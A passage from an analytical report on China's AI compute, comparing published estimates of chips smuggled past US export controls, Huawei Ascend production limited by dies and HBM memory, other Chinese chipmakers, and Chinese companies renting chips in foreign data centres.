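A simpler example shows why that doesn't happen. Suppose each route is equally likely to give 200,000, 600,000 or 1.4 million, for a median of 600,000. Averaging one draw from each route produces nine equally likely pairs, and the median of their averages is 800,000 because a draw of 1.4 million raises an average more than a draw of 200,000 lowers it. The interval narrows because an extreme average requires extreme draws from both routes, so the chance of getting 200,000 falls from one in three to one in nine.

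That narrowing is justified only if the two routes' errors are independent, but the routes share some evidence. Five of the smaller cases appear in both, and some of the chips the Financial Times saw on sale in 2025 may have been Supermicro's. If both routes tended to be wrong in the same direction, the combined interval would be nearly as wide as the separate ones. It would start at roughly 200,000 H100e instead of 290,000 and end closer to 2 million than to 1.6 million.

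### Three estimates with shared inputs

Grunewald and Fist's median of about 140,000 smuggled chips covers only 2024, while ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100e covers the whole period through 2025. Epoch AI compared the results year by year:

| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100e | 90% interval for H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
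| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 | 176,000–565,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 |

The estimates are closer in number of chips than in computing power. For 2025, Epoch assumes that a larger share of the smuggled chips were Blackwells, each with the computing power of about two and a half H100s. For 2024, it assumes that 83% were Hoppers, while Grunewald and Fist's figures imply about 67%, with older A100s making up the rest.

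ChinaTalk's total contains a small conversion error. ChinaTalk counts each of the 140,000 chips in Grunewald and Fist's estimate for 2024 as a full H100e, although some are A100s. Converting the A100s properly lowers the 2024 figure to 103,000 H100e and the two-year total to about 415,000.

The three estimates share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk adopts Grunewald and Fist's result for 2024, and Epoch's resale method uses their ranges for the number of sellers that year and the sales per seller. For 2025, ChinaTalk and Epoch both rely on the Financial Times' report of more than $1 billion in sales and on the Supermicro indictment. If journalists in 2024 counted the same dealers several times under different names, all three estimates would be too high.

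A single new case can also change these models' estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e, after the Supermicro charges became public.

Grunewald and Fist made one check that didn't depend on reporters' sources. They found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, and the advertised stock implied that around 100,000 H100s were on sale in December 2024. They considered these data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can advertise chips they don't have and several sellers can advertise the same ones.

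### The gap in the Malaysian trade records

Customs data offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion in server trade with Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion. Juniewicz describes the $3.2 billion gap as consistent with smuggling.

At about $50,000 per chip, the price in a B200 system, $3.2 billion would buy 64,000 chips, or roughly 162,000 H100e. That is a quarter of Epoch's median, and it covers only one transit country. If importers declared black-market prices, which can be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's, the gap would represent only 80,000 to 110,000 H100e. These chips shouldn't be added to the 660,000, because they may include servers from the Supermicro or Megaspeed cases.

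Smuggling would explain why the gap runs in this direction. Selling the chips is legal in China, so an importer there has little reason to hide them from Chinese customs. An exporter in Malaysia has a reason to hide them from Malaysian customs, especially since the country introduced permits in 2025 for shipping American AI chips. In June 2026, Malaysian officers seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur airport that had been declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). A shipment worth $12.2 million that was seized later was also falsely declared, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

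There are also innocent reasons for two countries to record the same trade differently:

- Valuation: countries usually value exports without freight and insurance and imports with them, as the World Bank's *Malaysia Trade* figures do. This normally accounts for a few per cent, and China's figure is more than six times Malaysia's.
- Routing: if a server made in Malaysia travels through Hong Kong or Singapore, Malaysia may record an export to that place while China records an import of Malaysian origin. This could explain a large gap without any smuggling.
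- Classification: one customs office may record a shipment as servers and the other as computer parts. Tom's Hardware notes that the codes can't separate AI servers from cheap laptops.
- Reporting errors: large gaps also appear in trade that has nothing to do with AI chips. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, attributes part of the long-running gap between American and Chinese trade figures to under-reported US imports.

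Researchers could test the routing explanation by comparing Malaysia's recorded server exports to Hong Kong and Singapore with the server shipments those places recorded sending to China. They could also compare the price per kilogram, since AI servers cost far more than ordinary ones. Until someone rules out these explanations, the $3.2 billion suggests that smuggling through Malaysia could be large, but it isn't a reliable measure of how large.

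### Purchases and shipments on paper

C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that uses public records to investigate illicit networks, looked for individual transactions. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China from 2023 to 2025.

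At $25,000 per chip, the shipments contained around 540 chips. The university purchases bring the total to about 600, compared with Epoch's median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, and it says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, so the small number doesn't contradict Epoch's estimate. The findings show how little of the estimated total anyone can trace through public documents.

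The university records are useful because they come from the buyers, so they don't depend on indictments or on dealers' boasts to journalists. The purchases covered six cities, and the universities often bought the chips as part of much larger contracts, through companies without the relevant credentials. Some restricted purchases weren't for chips and add nothing to a total in H100e, such as a contract for Nvidia networking equipment listed in C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026).

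Chips that reach Hong Kong may not stay in China. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* identified Chinese companies that offer to sell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia from warehouses in Hong Kong. These offers may not have led to sales, so the effect on China's total is unknown.

### Nvidia's objections and a much higher claim

Jensen Huang has said there is "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and that servers weighing nearly two tons are easy to track, according to Quartz. Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told lawmakers that diversion was "a fact". Sun's guilty plea and the Shanghai loan documents now support Kessler's claim.

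A server's weight doesn't matter much if the server is shipped as ordinary freight under a false description. Inspections can also miss diverted servers. According to Patel, prosecutors allege that Sun and another man used a hair dryer to remove serial-number stickers and put them on dummy servers. An inspector could then have found the expected serial numbers on machines without the expected chips.

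Nvidia's objections about quantity are stronger. Most of the 660,000 H100e estimate comes from assumptions about unobserved smuggling, and the 50,000 missing Megaspeed chips may turn out to be in Malaysia. A full public inventory of Megaspeed's hardware, with serial numbers matched to a complete list of purchases, would settle the largest open question about the known cases.

At the other extreme, according to Benzinga, Culper Research, a short seller that profits if Nvidia's share price falls, alleged that Chinese demand accounted for more than 20% of Nvidia's compute revenue in its 2026 fiscal year. In the first nine months alone, 20% of that revenue would be $22 billion, enough to buy about 600,000 B200s, equivalent to 1.5 million H100e. That is close to the top of Epoch's interval for two years of smuggling. But Culper's figure also includes sales to intermediaries in Southeast Asia,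 whose chips may stay there for Chinese customers to rent, so it isn't an estimate of smuggling alone.

Even an accurate count of smuggled chips wouldn't show how much of their computing power is usable. Nvidia won't service clusters built from them, and ChinaTalk considers it an open question how well other engineers can repair the hardware. The published estimates count every smuggled chip at full power, with no deduction for failed chips.

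## Estimating China's own chip production

Every Huawei Ascend chip needs processor dies and memory, so the supply of those parts limits how many Huawei can make. Analysts use this limit to estimate production, which they can't observe directly. Their estimates for 2025 still range from 200,000 to 1 million chips.

### Dies, memory and packaging

An Ascend 910C contains two processor dies and eight stacks of HBM. A packaging plant joins them, and some of the finished packages don't work. The calculation is:

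finished chips = share of packages that work × the smaller of (dies ÷ 2) and (memory stacks ÷ 8)

The table compares two amounts of memory, seven million stacks and two million stacks, assuming that Huawei has 2.9 million dies and that 70% of packages work. Samsung shipped seven million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce two million in 2026.

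| | 7 million stacks | 2 million stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Chips the dies allow | 1,450,000 | 1,450,000 |
| Chips the memory allows | 875,000 | 250,000 |
| Finished chips after packaging losses | 612,500 | 175,000 |

Memory supply limits chip production in both cases. With 2 million memory stacks, Huawei could use only 500,000 of its dies, so a million more dies would not increase the number of chips it could make.

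Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that 2 million stacks would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. But at eight stacks per chip, 250,000 chips would use all 2 million, leaving none for packaging losses.

### How many dies China can make

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes Huawei's dies in China. The number depends on SMIC's wafers, the share that goes to Ascends, the size of the die and the yield, which is the share of dies that work:

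working dies = wafers × Huawei's share × dies per wafer × yield

SMIC doesn't publish its yield, the share of dies that work. Epoch AI illustrates the effect of die size by assuming that 70% of the 137-square-millimetre dies made for a Huawei phone chip work. With the same number of defects per square millimetre, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. The same assumption gives about 18% for the 910C's dies, which are about 665 square millimetres each.

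Here is a rough calculation for 2026, again with 70% of packages working:

1. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month, or 720,000 a year.
2. If 10% went to Ascends, Huawei would get 72,000 wafers.
3. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 80 dies of this size, so Huawei would get 5.8 million dies.
4. At a yield of 18%, about 1 million would work.
5. Those would be enough for roughly 510,000 910Cs, or 360,000 after packaging losses.

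That is still twice as many chips as 2 million memory stacks would allow. The result is very uncertain, though, because it would double if either the yield or Huawei's share doubled.

The Ascend 950 uses smaller dies, of about 400 square millimetres. Around 143 fit on a wafer, and about 35% of them would work under the same assumption, so each wafer would provide 50 working dies instead of 14. Although a 950 is less powerful than a 910C, Huawei would get more than twice as much computing power from each wafer.

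Patel and colleagues thought that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its capacity, which roughly fits these numbers. They also wrote that 20,000 wafers a month could supply "millions" of dies a month. That can't be right for the 910C, because 20,000 wafers have room for only 1.6 million of its dies, including defective ones.

### The foreign stockpiles

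Huawei didn't have to rely on SMIC in 2024 and 2025 because it obtained about 2.9 million dies from TSMC, buying them through the Chinese company Sophgo despite US export controls. Each 910C uses two dies, so these are enough for at most 1.45 million 910Cs, although some reports describe them as a stockpile of 2 million to 3 million AI chips.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. If about 50,000 of the 2024 chips were 910Cs, making both years' chips took 2 million dies, or 2.9 million if only 70% of packages worked. TSMC's dies alone could therefore have supplied every Ascend shipped in both years. SMIC was also making dies, so some of TSMC's were probably left over. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out within nine months.

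Chinese companies also stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks, and Samsung directly supplied 11.4 million of them. The US government announced controls on this memory on 2 December 2024 but didn't require full compliance until the end of the month, which gave Samsung time to ship more.

Epoch AI estimates how much of the memory Huawei had left at the start of 2026:

1. Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
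2. It put four stacks in each of 300,000 910Bs and eight in each of 610,000 910Cs, for a total of 6.1 million.
3. Epoch assumes that 80% of packages worked, so Huawei used up about 7.6 million stacks.
4. The remaining 2.8 million were enough for another 280,000 910Cs, after packaging losses.

If only 70% of packages worked, the remaining memory would be enough for just 150,000 chips, because Huawei would have already used more of the stockpile and would lose more of what was left.

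### Rival counts for 2025

The US Commerce Department gave the lowest figure for 2025, and Nvidia the highest. Nvidia gave its figure in a report to the US government while seeking permission to sell more chips to China, according to The Wire China, which reviewed the report. The table also includes the estimates that You and colleagues collected for Epoch, and a count by the market research firm IDC, reported in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026).

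| Estimate | 910B | 910C | All Ascends |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | | | at most 200,000 |
| Bloomberg | | about 300,000 | |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| You and colleagues | about 200,000 | about 600,000 | about 800,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| IDC | | | 812,000 |
| Nvidia | | | 1 million |

You et al. follow SemiAnalysis because its work is the most detailed, so the agreement between those two rows isn't independent support. IDC published its count after the year ended, which makes it better evidence than a forecast. But IDC also counts about 160,000 AMD cards shipped to China in 2025, roughly five times Epoch's estimate for AMD's export chip. IDC may be including weaker cards, and some of Huawei's 812,000 could be weaker too.

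Total computing power depends on the mix of chips as well as the number. Bernstein's estimate has 12% fewer chips than Epoch's but 25% less computing power, about 395,000 H100e compared with 530,000, because more of its chips are the less powerful 910B. Epoch's 90% interval runs from 450,000 to 620,000 H100e. Even if all 200,000 chips in the official figure were 910Cs, they would provide only about 160,000 H100e.

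In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire, a former US official who helped design the chip controls, used 400,000 chips as a median case for 2025 and 800,000 as an aggressive one. McGuire also attributed an estimate of 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips to SemiAnalysis. However, SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts a similar range for 2026 and gives a figure of 805,000 for 2025.

### Does the official figure leave out foreign parts?

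You and colleagues suggest that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) also described the figure as what Huawei could "indigenously manufacture". Foreign parts were important. A teardown of Huawei's 910C found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix.

But the officials' public remarks don't include that condition. In June 2025 a congressman asked the Commerce Department's Jeffrey Kessler whether the figure was the government's formal estimate and which chips it covered. Kessler answered that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascends that year, according to Zafar's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. TrendForce, a market research firm, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had applied the same number to advanced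 chips of the kind used in AI systems or smartphones. The number can't include phone chips, because Huawei ships tens of millions of phones.

If the official figure covered only chips with Chinese dies and Chinese memory, it should have been much lower than 200,000. CXMT had shipped very little HBM by September 2025, so Huawei could have made only a few such chips that year.

The explanation works better if the figure covers chips with Chinese dies and memory from any country. The other 600,000 Ascends could then have used dies from TSMC. Yet Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs. The explanation holds only if officials thought SMIC's output was far lower. McGuire considers that possible, and suggests that TSMC may have made most or even all of the dies in the 910B and 910C.

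The two sides could therefore plausibly have counted different things, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. About 800,000 is the better figure for a national total, because a 910C adds the same computing power whether its memory is Korean or Chinese. A count of chips made from Chinese parts is more useful for predicting output after the foreign stockpiles run out.

### Huawei's output in 2026

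Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascends that year, nearly twice as many as in 2025. It added up the chips that each source of memory could support:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | lower-bandwidth memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | foreign stockpile, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
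| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Epoch estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100e. Huawei's output would be a quarter of Nvidia's by number of chips but less than 4% by computing power. At the extremes of Epoch's intervals, Huawei's output would be at most 6% of Nvidia's by computing power.

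The 950PR accounts for most of the growth. It probably uses LPDDR, a type of memory that is slower than HBM but that CXMT already makes in large quantities. Epoch infers the memory type from the chip's bandwidth and from an image in which the memory appears to be too far from the processor dies to be HBM. Huawei calls the memory a proprietary form of HBM and hasn't disclosed who makes it.

Epoch's total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends. But half of Epoch's total comes from a reported Huawei plan to ship 750,000 950PRs, so the match is weaker evidence than it would be if the two figures were independent.

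The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, reported in late November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet. Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* had also cited an industry source who thought CXMT was unlikely to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026. Without those 950DTs, Huawei's total would fall to about 760,000 H100e. But Downing also reported that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the source, so it may have a supplier that outsiders don't know about.

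Epoch calls its estimate of smuggled memory "highly uncertain and speculative". It starts with two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, that allegedly sold HBM to China. Epoch assumes their unusually high revenue came from smuggled HBM and divides it by $15 per gigabyte to estimate the quantity. However, Chinese buyers pay several times the normal price for grey-market HBM, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026). If the distributors charged $45 per gigabyte, Epoch's method would give a third as much smuggled memory, and Huawei would make about 150,000 fewer chips in 2026. The error would be smaller if later middlemen added most of the markup.

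The Institute for Progress has a much lower estimate for 2026. In Senate testimony, Feith (2026) cited its forecast that Huawei would produce 1% to 2% as much AI computing power as the United States. The institute put American production at 6.89 million B300-equivalents, or about 17.4 million H100e, so Huawei would produce roughly 170,000 to 350,000 H100e. That is more than Epoch expects from Chinese HBM alone, but less than half of Epoch's total for all sources of memory.

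Demand for Huawei's chips appears to exceed supply. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reported that the price of a 910C board rose from about 90,000 yuan at the start of 2026 to more than 110,000 by September. DeepSeek alone reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at one site, half of Epoch's estimate for the year.

### Projections to 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI projects that Huawei could make just under 1 million H100e in 2028 using only Chinese HBM. That would be about 1% of Nvidia's output, which Epoch expects to approach 100 million. The projection excludes smuggled HBM, foreign stockpiles and chips with slower memory, so the comparable figure for Huawei in 2026 is 121,000.

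The projection depends on how quickly CXMT converts its factories to HBM. SemiAnalysis expects the company to raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. Epoch also assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, which fits a Tom's Hardware report that XMC had bought equipment for about 3,000 wafers a month.

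Assumptions about timing have a large effect on the near-term estimates. Epoch treats SemiAnalysis's figures as the rate at the end of each year and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. Together these assumptions cut the 2026 estimate for Chinese HBM from nearly 1 million chips to 240,000.

Memory will account for less of Nvidia's lead over Huawei if CXMT expands as planned. Epoch estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers in 2026, but will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory is expected to grow from 2.7 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia about 200 times as much total computing power in 2026 and about 100 times as much in 2028.

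Smuggling more HBM wouldn't close the gap with Nvidia. If in 2028 Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as it got from Chinese makers, it could produce about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's output. The memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Epoch considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

For 2030, Epoch considered a more favourable scenario, in which China makes 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then produce 12 million to 18 million H100e that year, at most 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

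### The case for higher output

Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all the dies that Chinese factories could produce. Those chips would equal about 4 million H100e, or 17% of Nvidia's output. Making them would take 40 million HBM stacks, three times the foreign stockpile.

The supply of dies might also limit production. Five million 910Cs need 10 million working dies, even without packaging losses. Making them would take nearly all of SMIC's advanced capacity at a yield of 18%, but less than half at 40%. Patel and colleagues think that SMIC can improve its yields. They also point out that Huawei is building its own factories, which by some reports could produce more than SMIC in 2026.

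Nvidia's report to the US government was also optimistic about Chinese production, predicting that SMIC would be making 50,000 910Cs a month by the end of 2026 and several million 910Bs by 2027. Nvidia had a commercial reason to emphasise Huawei's strength, and it relied on outside estimates rather than its own modelling. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher on AI chips, asked why Huawei would have gone to TSMC if China could make so many chips itself.

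The forecasts also differ less in computing power than in number of chips. Three million 910Bs would equal only 0.8 million to 1.2 million H100e, close to Epoch's estimate for all Ascends in 2026. In McGuire's aggressive scenario, Huawei would make 4 million Ascend 950s in 2027, or about 2 million H100e, which is 2% of the output McGuire expects from Nvidia that year.

Huawei has already found a way around the shortage of HBM, which is a better reason to expect higher output. Patel and colleagues predicted that, without smuggled HBM, Ascend production would fall in 2026. They considered slower memory unsuitable for leading language models and for running models on a large scale. Huawei then designed the 950PR for the stage of inference in which a model processes the user's input, which needs less memory bandwidth than generating the reply. If Epoch is right, Huawei is making as many 950PRs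 in 2026 as all HBM-based Ascends combined.

Huawei has also brought forward its next generation of chips, the Ascend 960, which it had planned to launch at the end of 2027. It now plans to launch the 960DT in the first quarter of that year and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). An earlier launch could give each chip more computing power, but Huawei would still need memory for it. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that Huawei admitted at the same event that supply couldn't keep up with demand.

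### Other Chinese chipmakers

ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that Chinese companies had produced about 904,000 H100e to date, with a 90% interval from 560,000 to 1.1 million. The table shows ChinaTalk's figures beside IDC's shipment figures for 2025. IDC gave percentages for Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar, so their shipment numbers are approximate.

| Maker | Chips to date (ChinaTalk) | H100e (ChinaTalk) | Chips shipped in 2025 (IDC) |
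|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1,250,000 | 701,000 | 812,000 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 470,000 | 70,500 | 265,000 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 44,000 | 116,000 |
| Hygon | 160,000 | 26,600 | 82,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 200,000 | 25,800 | 116,000 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 15,000 | |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 9,600 | 50,000 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 6,100 | 66,000 |
| Moore Threads and Biren | 37,000 | 6,100 | |
| Total | 2,445,000 | 904,000 | 1,650,000 |

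The smaller makers account for almost half of the chips but less than a quarter of the computing power. Several of ChinaTalk's counts for them stop around mid-2025, and its figure for MetaX is well below IDC's for 2025 alone. Using IDC's figure would add about 10,000 H100e, or 1% of the total.

An error in the count of Huawei chips would matter much more. ChinaTalk considers its domestic total more reliable than its smuggling estimate because companies report their shipments. But its Huawei figures, which make up more than three-quarters of the domestic computing power, come from Epoch's synthesis of analysts' estimates. If Huawei had made only 200,000 chips in 2025, all of them 910Cs, the total would be about 530,000 H100e, just below the bottom of ChinaTalk's interval.

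Newer data suggest that the smaller companies are growing rapidly. According to TrendForce, Iluvatar has doubled its shipments to ByteDance, reaching 100,000 chips in 2026. That is nearly twice as many as ChinaTalk counted for all of Iluvatar's buyers through mid-2025.

DIGITIMES forecast that Chinese companies would ship 2.12 million high-end AI chips in 2026, up 136% from 2025, with Huawei taking more than half of the domestic market. That growth rate implies about 900,000 chips in 2025, far fewer than IDC's figure of 1.65 million, so DIGITIMES probably leaves out weaker chips. If Huawei makes 1.5 million of the 2026 total, the other companies would make about 620,000. If those chips matched ChinaTalk's average for Cambricon, they would add roughly 160,000 H100e.

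These companies also compete with Huawei for memory. Cambricon and T-Head are reportedly testing HBM from CXMT, and any stacks they buy won't be available for Ascends. Adding up each company's production plans could therefore count more chips than China has enough memory to make.

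## Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese companies also rent chips in data centres outside China. They send their programs and data to the chips over the internet and download the results. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, has been training AI systems for finance and science on about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026).

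Customs records show these chips in Indonesia, and a count by owner assigns them to their buyer. Only the rental contract and the cloud company's bills show that the user is Chinese.

### Why renting was legal

In January 2009 BIS advised that supplying computing power through the cloud was outside its export regulations, and it repeated that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. But since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even at an address outside China, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. A Chinese company that wanted to use Blackwell chips in Malaysia therefore had a good reason to rent them instead of buying them.

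Chinese companies could also legally rent chips inside the United States. Tan thinks some probably do but most prefer other countries because the US government can gather intelligence more easily at home. Little public information is available about these rentals.

### ChinaTalk's estimate

ChinaTalk puts remote access at 1,026,000 H100e, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. That makes it the largest of the four channels, ahead of the 904,000 H100e from Chinese chipmakers. The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, the method of repeated random draws that Epoch also uses for smuggling. In outline, the calculation is:

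remote access = (clusters built abroad for Chinese companies + capacity rented in other data centres) × a multiplier for undiscovered access

The biggest variable in ChinaTalk's estimate is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that involves ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle. ChinaTalk adds ranges for Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia, and a narrow range for INF Tech, whose chip count is known. It bases its ranges for data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia on tender documents and other reports.

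The multiplier adjusts for unknown rentals, as the detection rate in the smuggling estimates adjusts for undetected smuggling, and nobody has measured either. If the known deals add up to 670,000 H100e, a multiplier of about 1.5 would give ChinaTalk's median. That multiplier assumes that two-thirds of all rentals are known. If only a third were known, the total would be 2 million, above the top of ChinaTalk's range.

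That range is probably too narrow. Its top is only three times its bottom, compared with seven times for smuggled chips, even though ChinaTalk calls remote access "the mother of all uncertainties". The writer had heard many stories of Chinese customers pressing smaller cloud companies for capacity, but didn't know how many of those companies had agreed.

### The Johor cluster

SemiAnalysis' *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* credits Oracle's relationship with ByteDance with making Johor the world's second-largest AI hub. DayOne Nusajaya is the largest campus there for which Epoch AI's figures were available. Epoch's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) estimates that the campus holds chips equivalent to 584,000 H100s and has 473 megawatts of power for computing equipment. Epoch inferred this from satellite and drone images, a model of the cooling equipment, company disclosures and the chips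 available at the time.

These methods can't identify the customer. Epoch lists the owner of the chips as unknown, so the campus may or may not be part of the Oracle and ByteDance project. If ByteDance uses the whole campus, its capacity there equals more than half of ChinaTalk's median estimate for the whole world. The comparison is loose, because Epoch's figure dates from October 2026 and ChinaTalk's from April.

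Knowing who owns a data center isn't enough to determine which country's companies use its chips. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026) attributes a site in Indonesia with 84,000 H100e to Oracle, which could be renting it to customers from any country.

### A ceiling and a floor

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, set limits on the total instead of simulating it. The upper limit starts with all the chips sold and removes those that Chinese companies couldn't be renting:

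1. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 come to about 20 million H100e.
2. Removing sales to China and to companies without a cloud business leaves about 16 million.
3. Removing the capacity that leading American AI developers use at cloud companies leaves about 11 million. King includes data centres that opened as late as May 2026, because new chips need three to six months of testing and preparation.
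4. King then examines Epoch's "Other" group, the Nvidia customers that Epoch doesn't list separately, and arrives at about 9 million available to rent.

The sales data show only that Chinese companies rent no more than nine million H100e abroad, or 45% of everything sold. The true figure must be far lower, because banks, drug companies, universities and thousands of other customers rent from the same clouds.

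The lower limit, 670,000 H100e, comes from rentals that journalists and others have reported. King thinks the true figure is probably near it, if the reports are accurate. Three deals give an idea of the evidence available, here converted at 2.53 H100e per Blackwell chip:

| Customer and location | Chips | H100e | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,300 | 5,800 | in use, November 2025 |
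| Tencent, through a Japanese cloud company | 15,000 | 38,000 | contract, December 2025 |
| ByteDance, Malaysia | 36,000 | 91,000 | plan, March 2026 |

Together they come to about 135,000 H100e, a fifth of King's lower bound. Most of that lower bound must therefore come from other projects, and an error about one very large site could change it substantially.

IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* cites King's lower bound and calculates that 670,000 H100e would raise China's access to computing power by about 60%. That implies a starting point of 1.1 million H100e, close to Epoch's count of official imports and Huawei chips. With a starting point of 1.9 million, which includes smuggled chips and those from smaller Chinese makers, the increase would be about 35%.

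### Contracted, online and used

Reported deals can include chips that aren't yet running, as the ByteDance plan shows. ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud to install chips worth about $2.5 billion, but Aolani said in March 2026 that it was operating only about $100 million of hardware, according to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026). At the deal's average price of about $69,000 per chip, $100 million would buy about 1,400 chips, or 3,700 H100e. Counting the whole plan would have overstated Aolani's capacity at that date by a factor of about 25.

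The same article describes the purchase as 500 GPUs comprising 36,000 chips. The 500 are almost certainly racks, since Nvidia's large Blackwell racks hold 72 chips each and 500 × 72 is 36,000.

Capacity that is online may also sit idle. According to Tan, much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia will serve Chinese customers on contracts of five to seven years. A customer that reserves chips for that long may not need all of them every day. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* that cloud companies can measure each customer's use from ordinary billing data, so these companies already have the data to work out how much reserved capacity is idle.

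A national total should count all rented capacity that is online, whether or not it is in use. Estimates of the chips inside China count every installed chip in full, even when it is idle, so the two parts of the total would otherwise be inconsistent.

### Counting each rented chip once

Cloud companies own many chips that other companies use. OpenAI gets most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, as Epoch AI notes, so adding OpenAI's capacity to theirs would count the same chips twice. The same mistake is possible between countries. Suppose an American company owns 100,000 H100e in Malaysia and rents 60,000 of them to a Chinese customer:

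| Method | United States | China | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| By owner | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| By user | 40,000 | 60,000 | 100,000 |
| Mixed | 100,000 | 60,000 | 160,000 |

The mixed method adds 60,000 H100e that don't exist. To avoid this, an estimator who adds rented chips to the Chinese total has to subtract them from the total of the owner's country, which isn't always the United States. Tencent's 15,000 chips should be subtracted from Japan's total if the Japanese cloud company owns them.

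Counting the rented chips in ChinaTalk's median estimate as China's raises ChinaTalk's figure for China from 1.8 million to 2.8 million H100e. American companies owned at least 15.6 million H100e at the end of 2025, so subtracting the rented chips would reduce the American total by less than 7%, even if American companies owned all of them.

The same chips can also be counted as both rented and smuggled. Epoch's smuggling estimate assumes that about half of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips reached China. If those chips are actually in Malaysia and rented to Chinese customers, an estimator should count them under remote access and subtract them from the smuggling estimate.

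### Whether distance prevents training

ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use this capacity for large-scale training, because of latency, the delay as data travels between two places. A reader replied that latency between China and foreign data centres shouldn't prevent training or be the main obstacle for most inference, and thought Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger problem.

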